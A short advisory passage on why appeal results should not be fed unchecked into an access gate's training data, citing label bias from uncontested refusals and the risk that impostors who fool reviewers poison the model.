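Feeding appeal results straight into the gate's training data would be a mistake. The data would include 800 genuine people marked as genuine and 9,200 marked as attackers, so a model trained on it could become more likely to refuse people like those 9,200. The operator should treat an uncontested refusal as unknown. Someone should also confirm each successful appeal before the model learns from it, because an impostor who fools one reviewer could otherwise make the gate more likely to admit other impostors.
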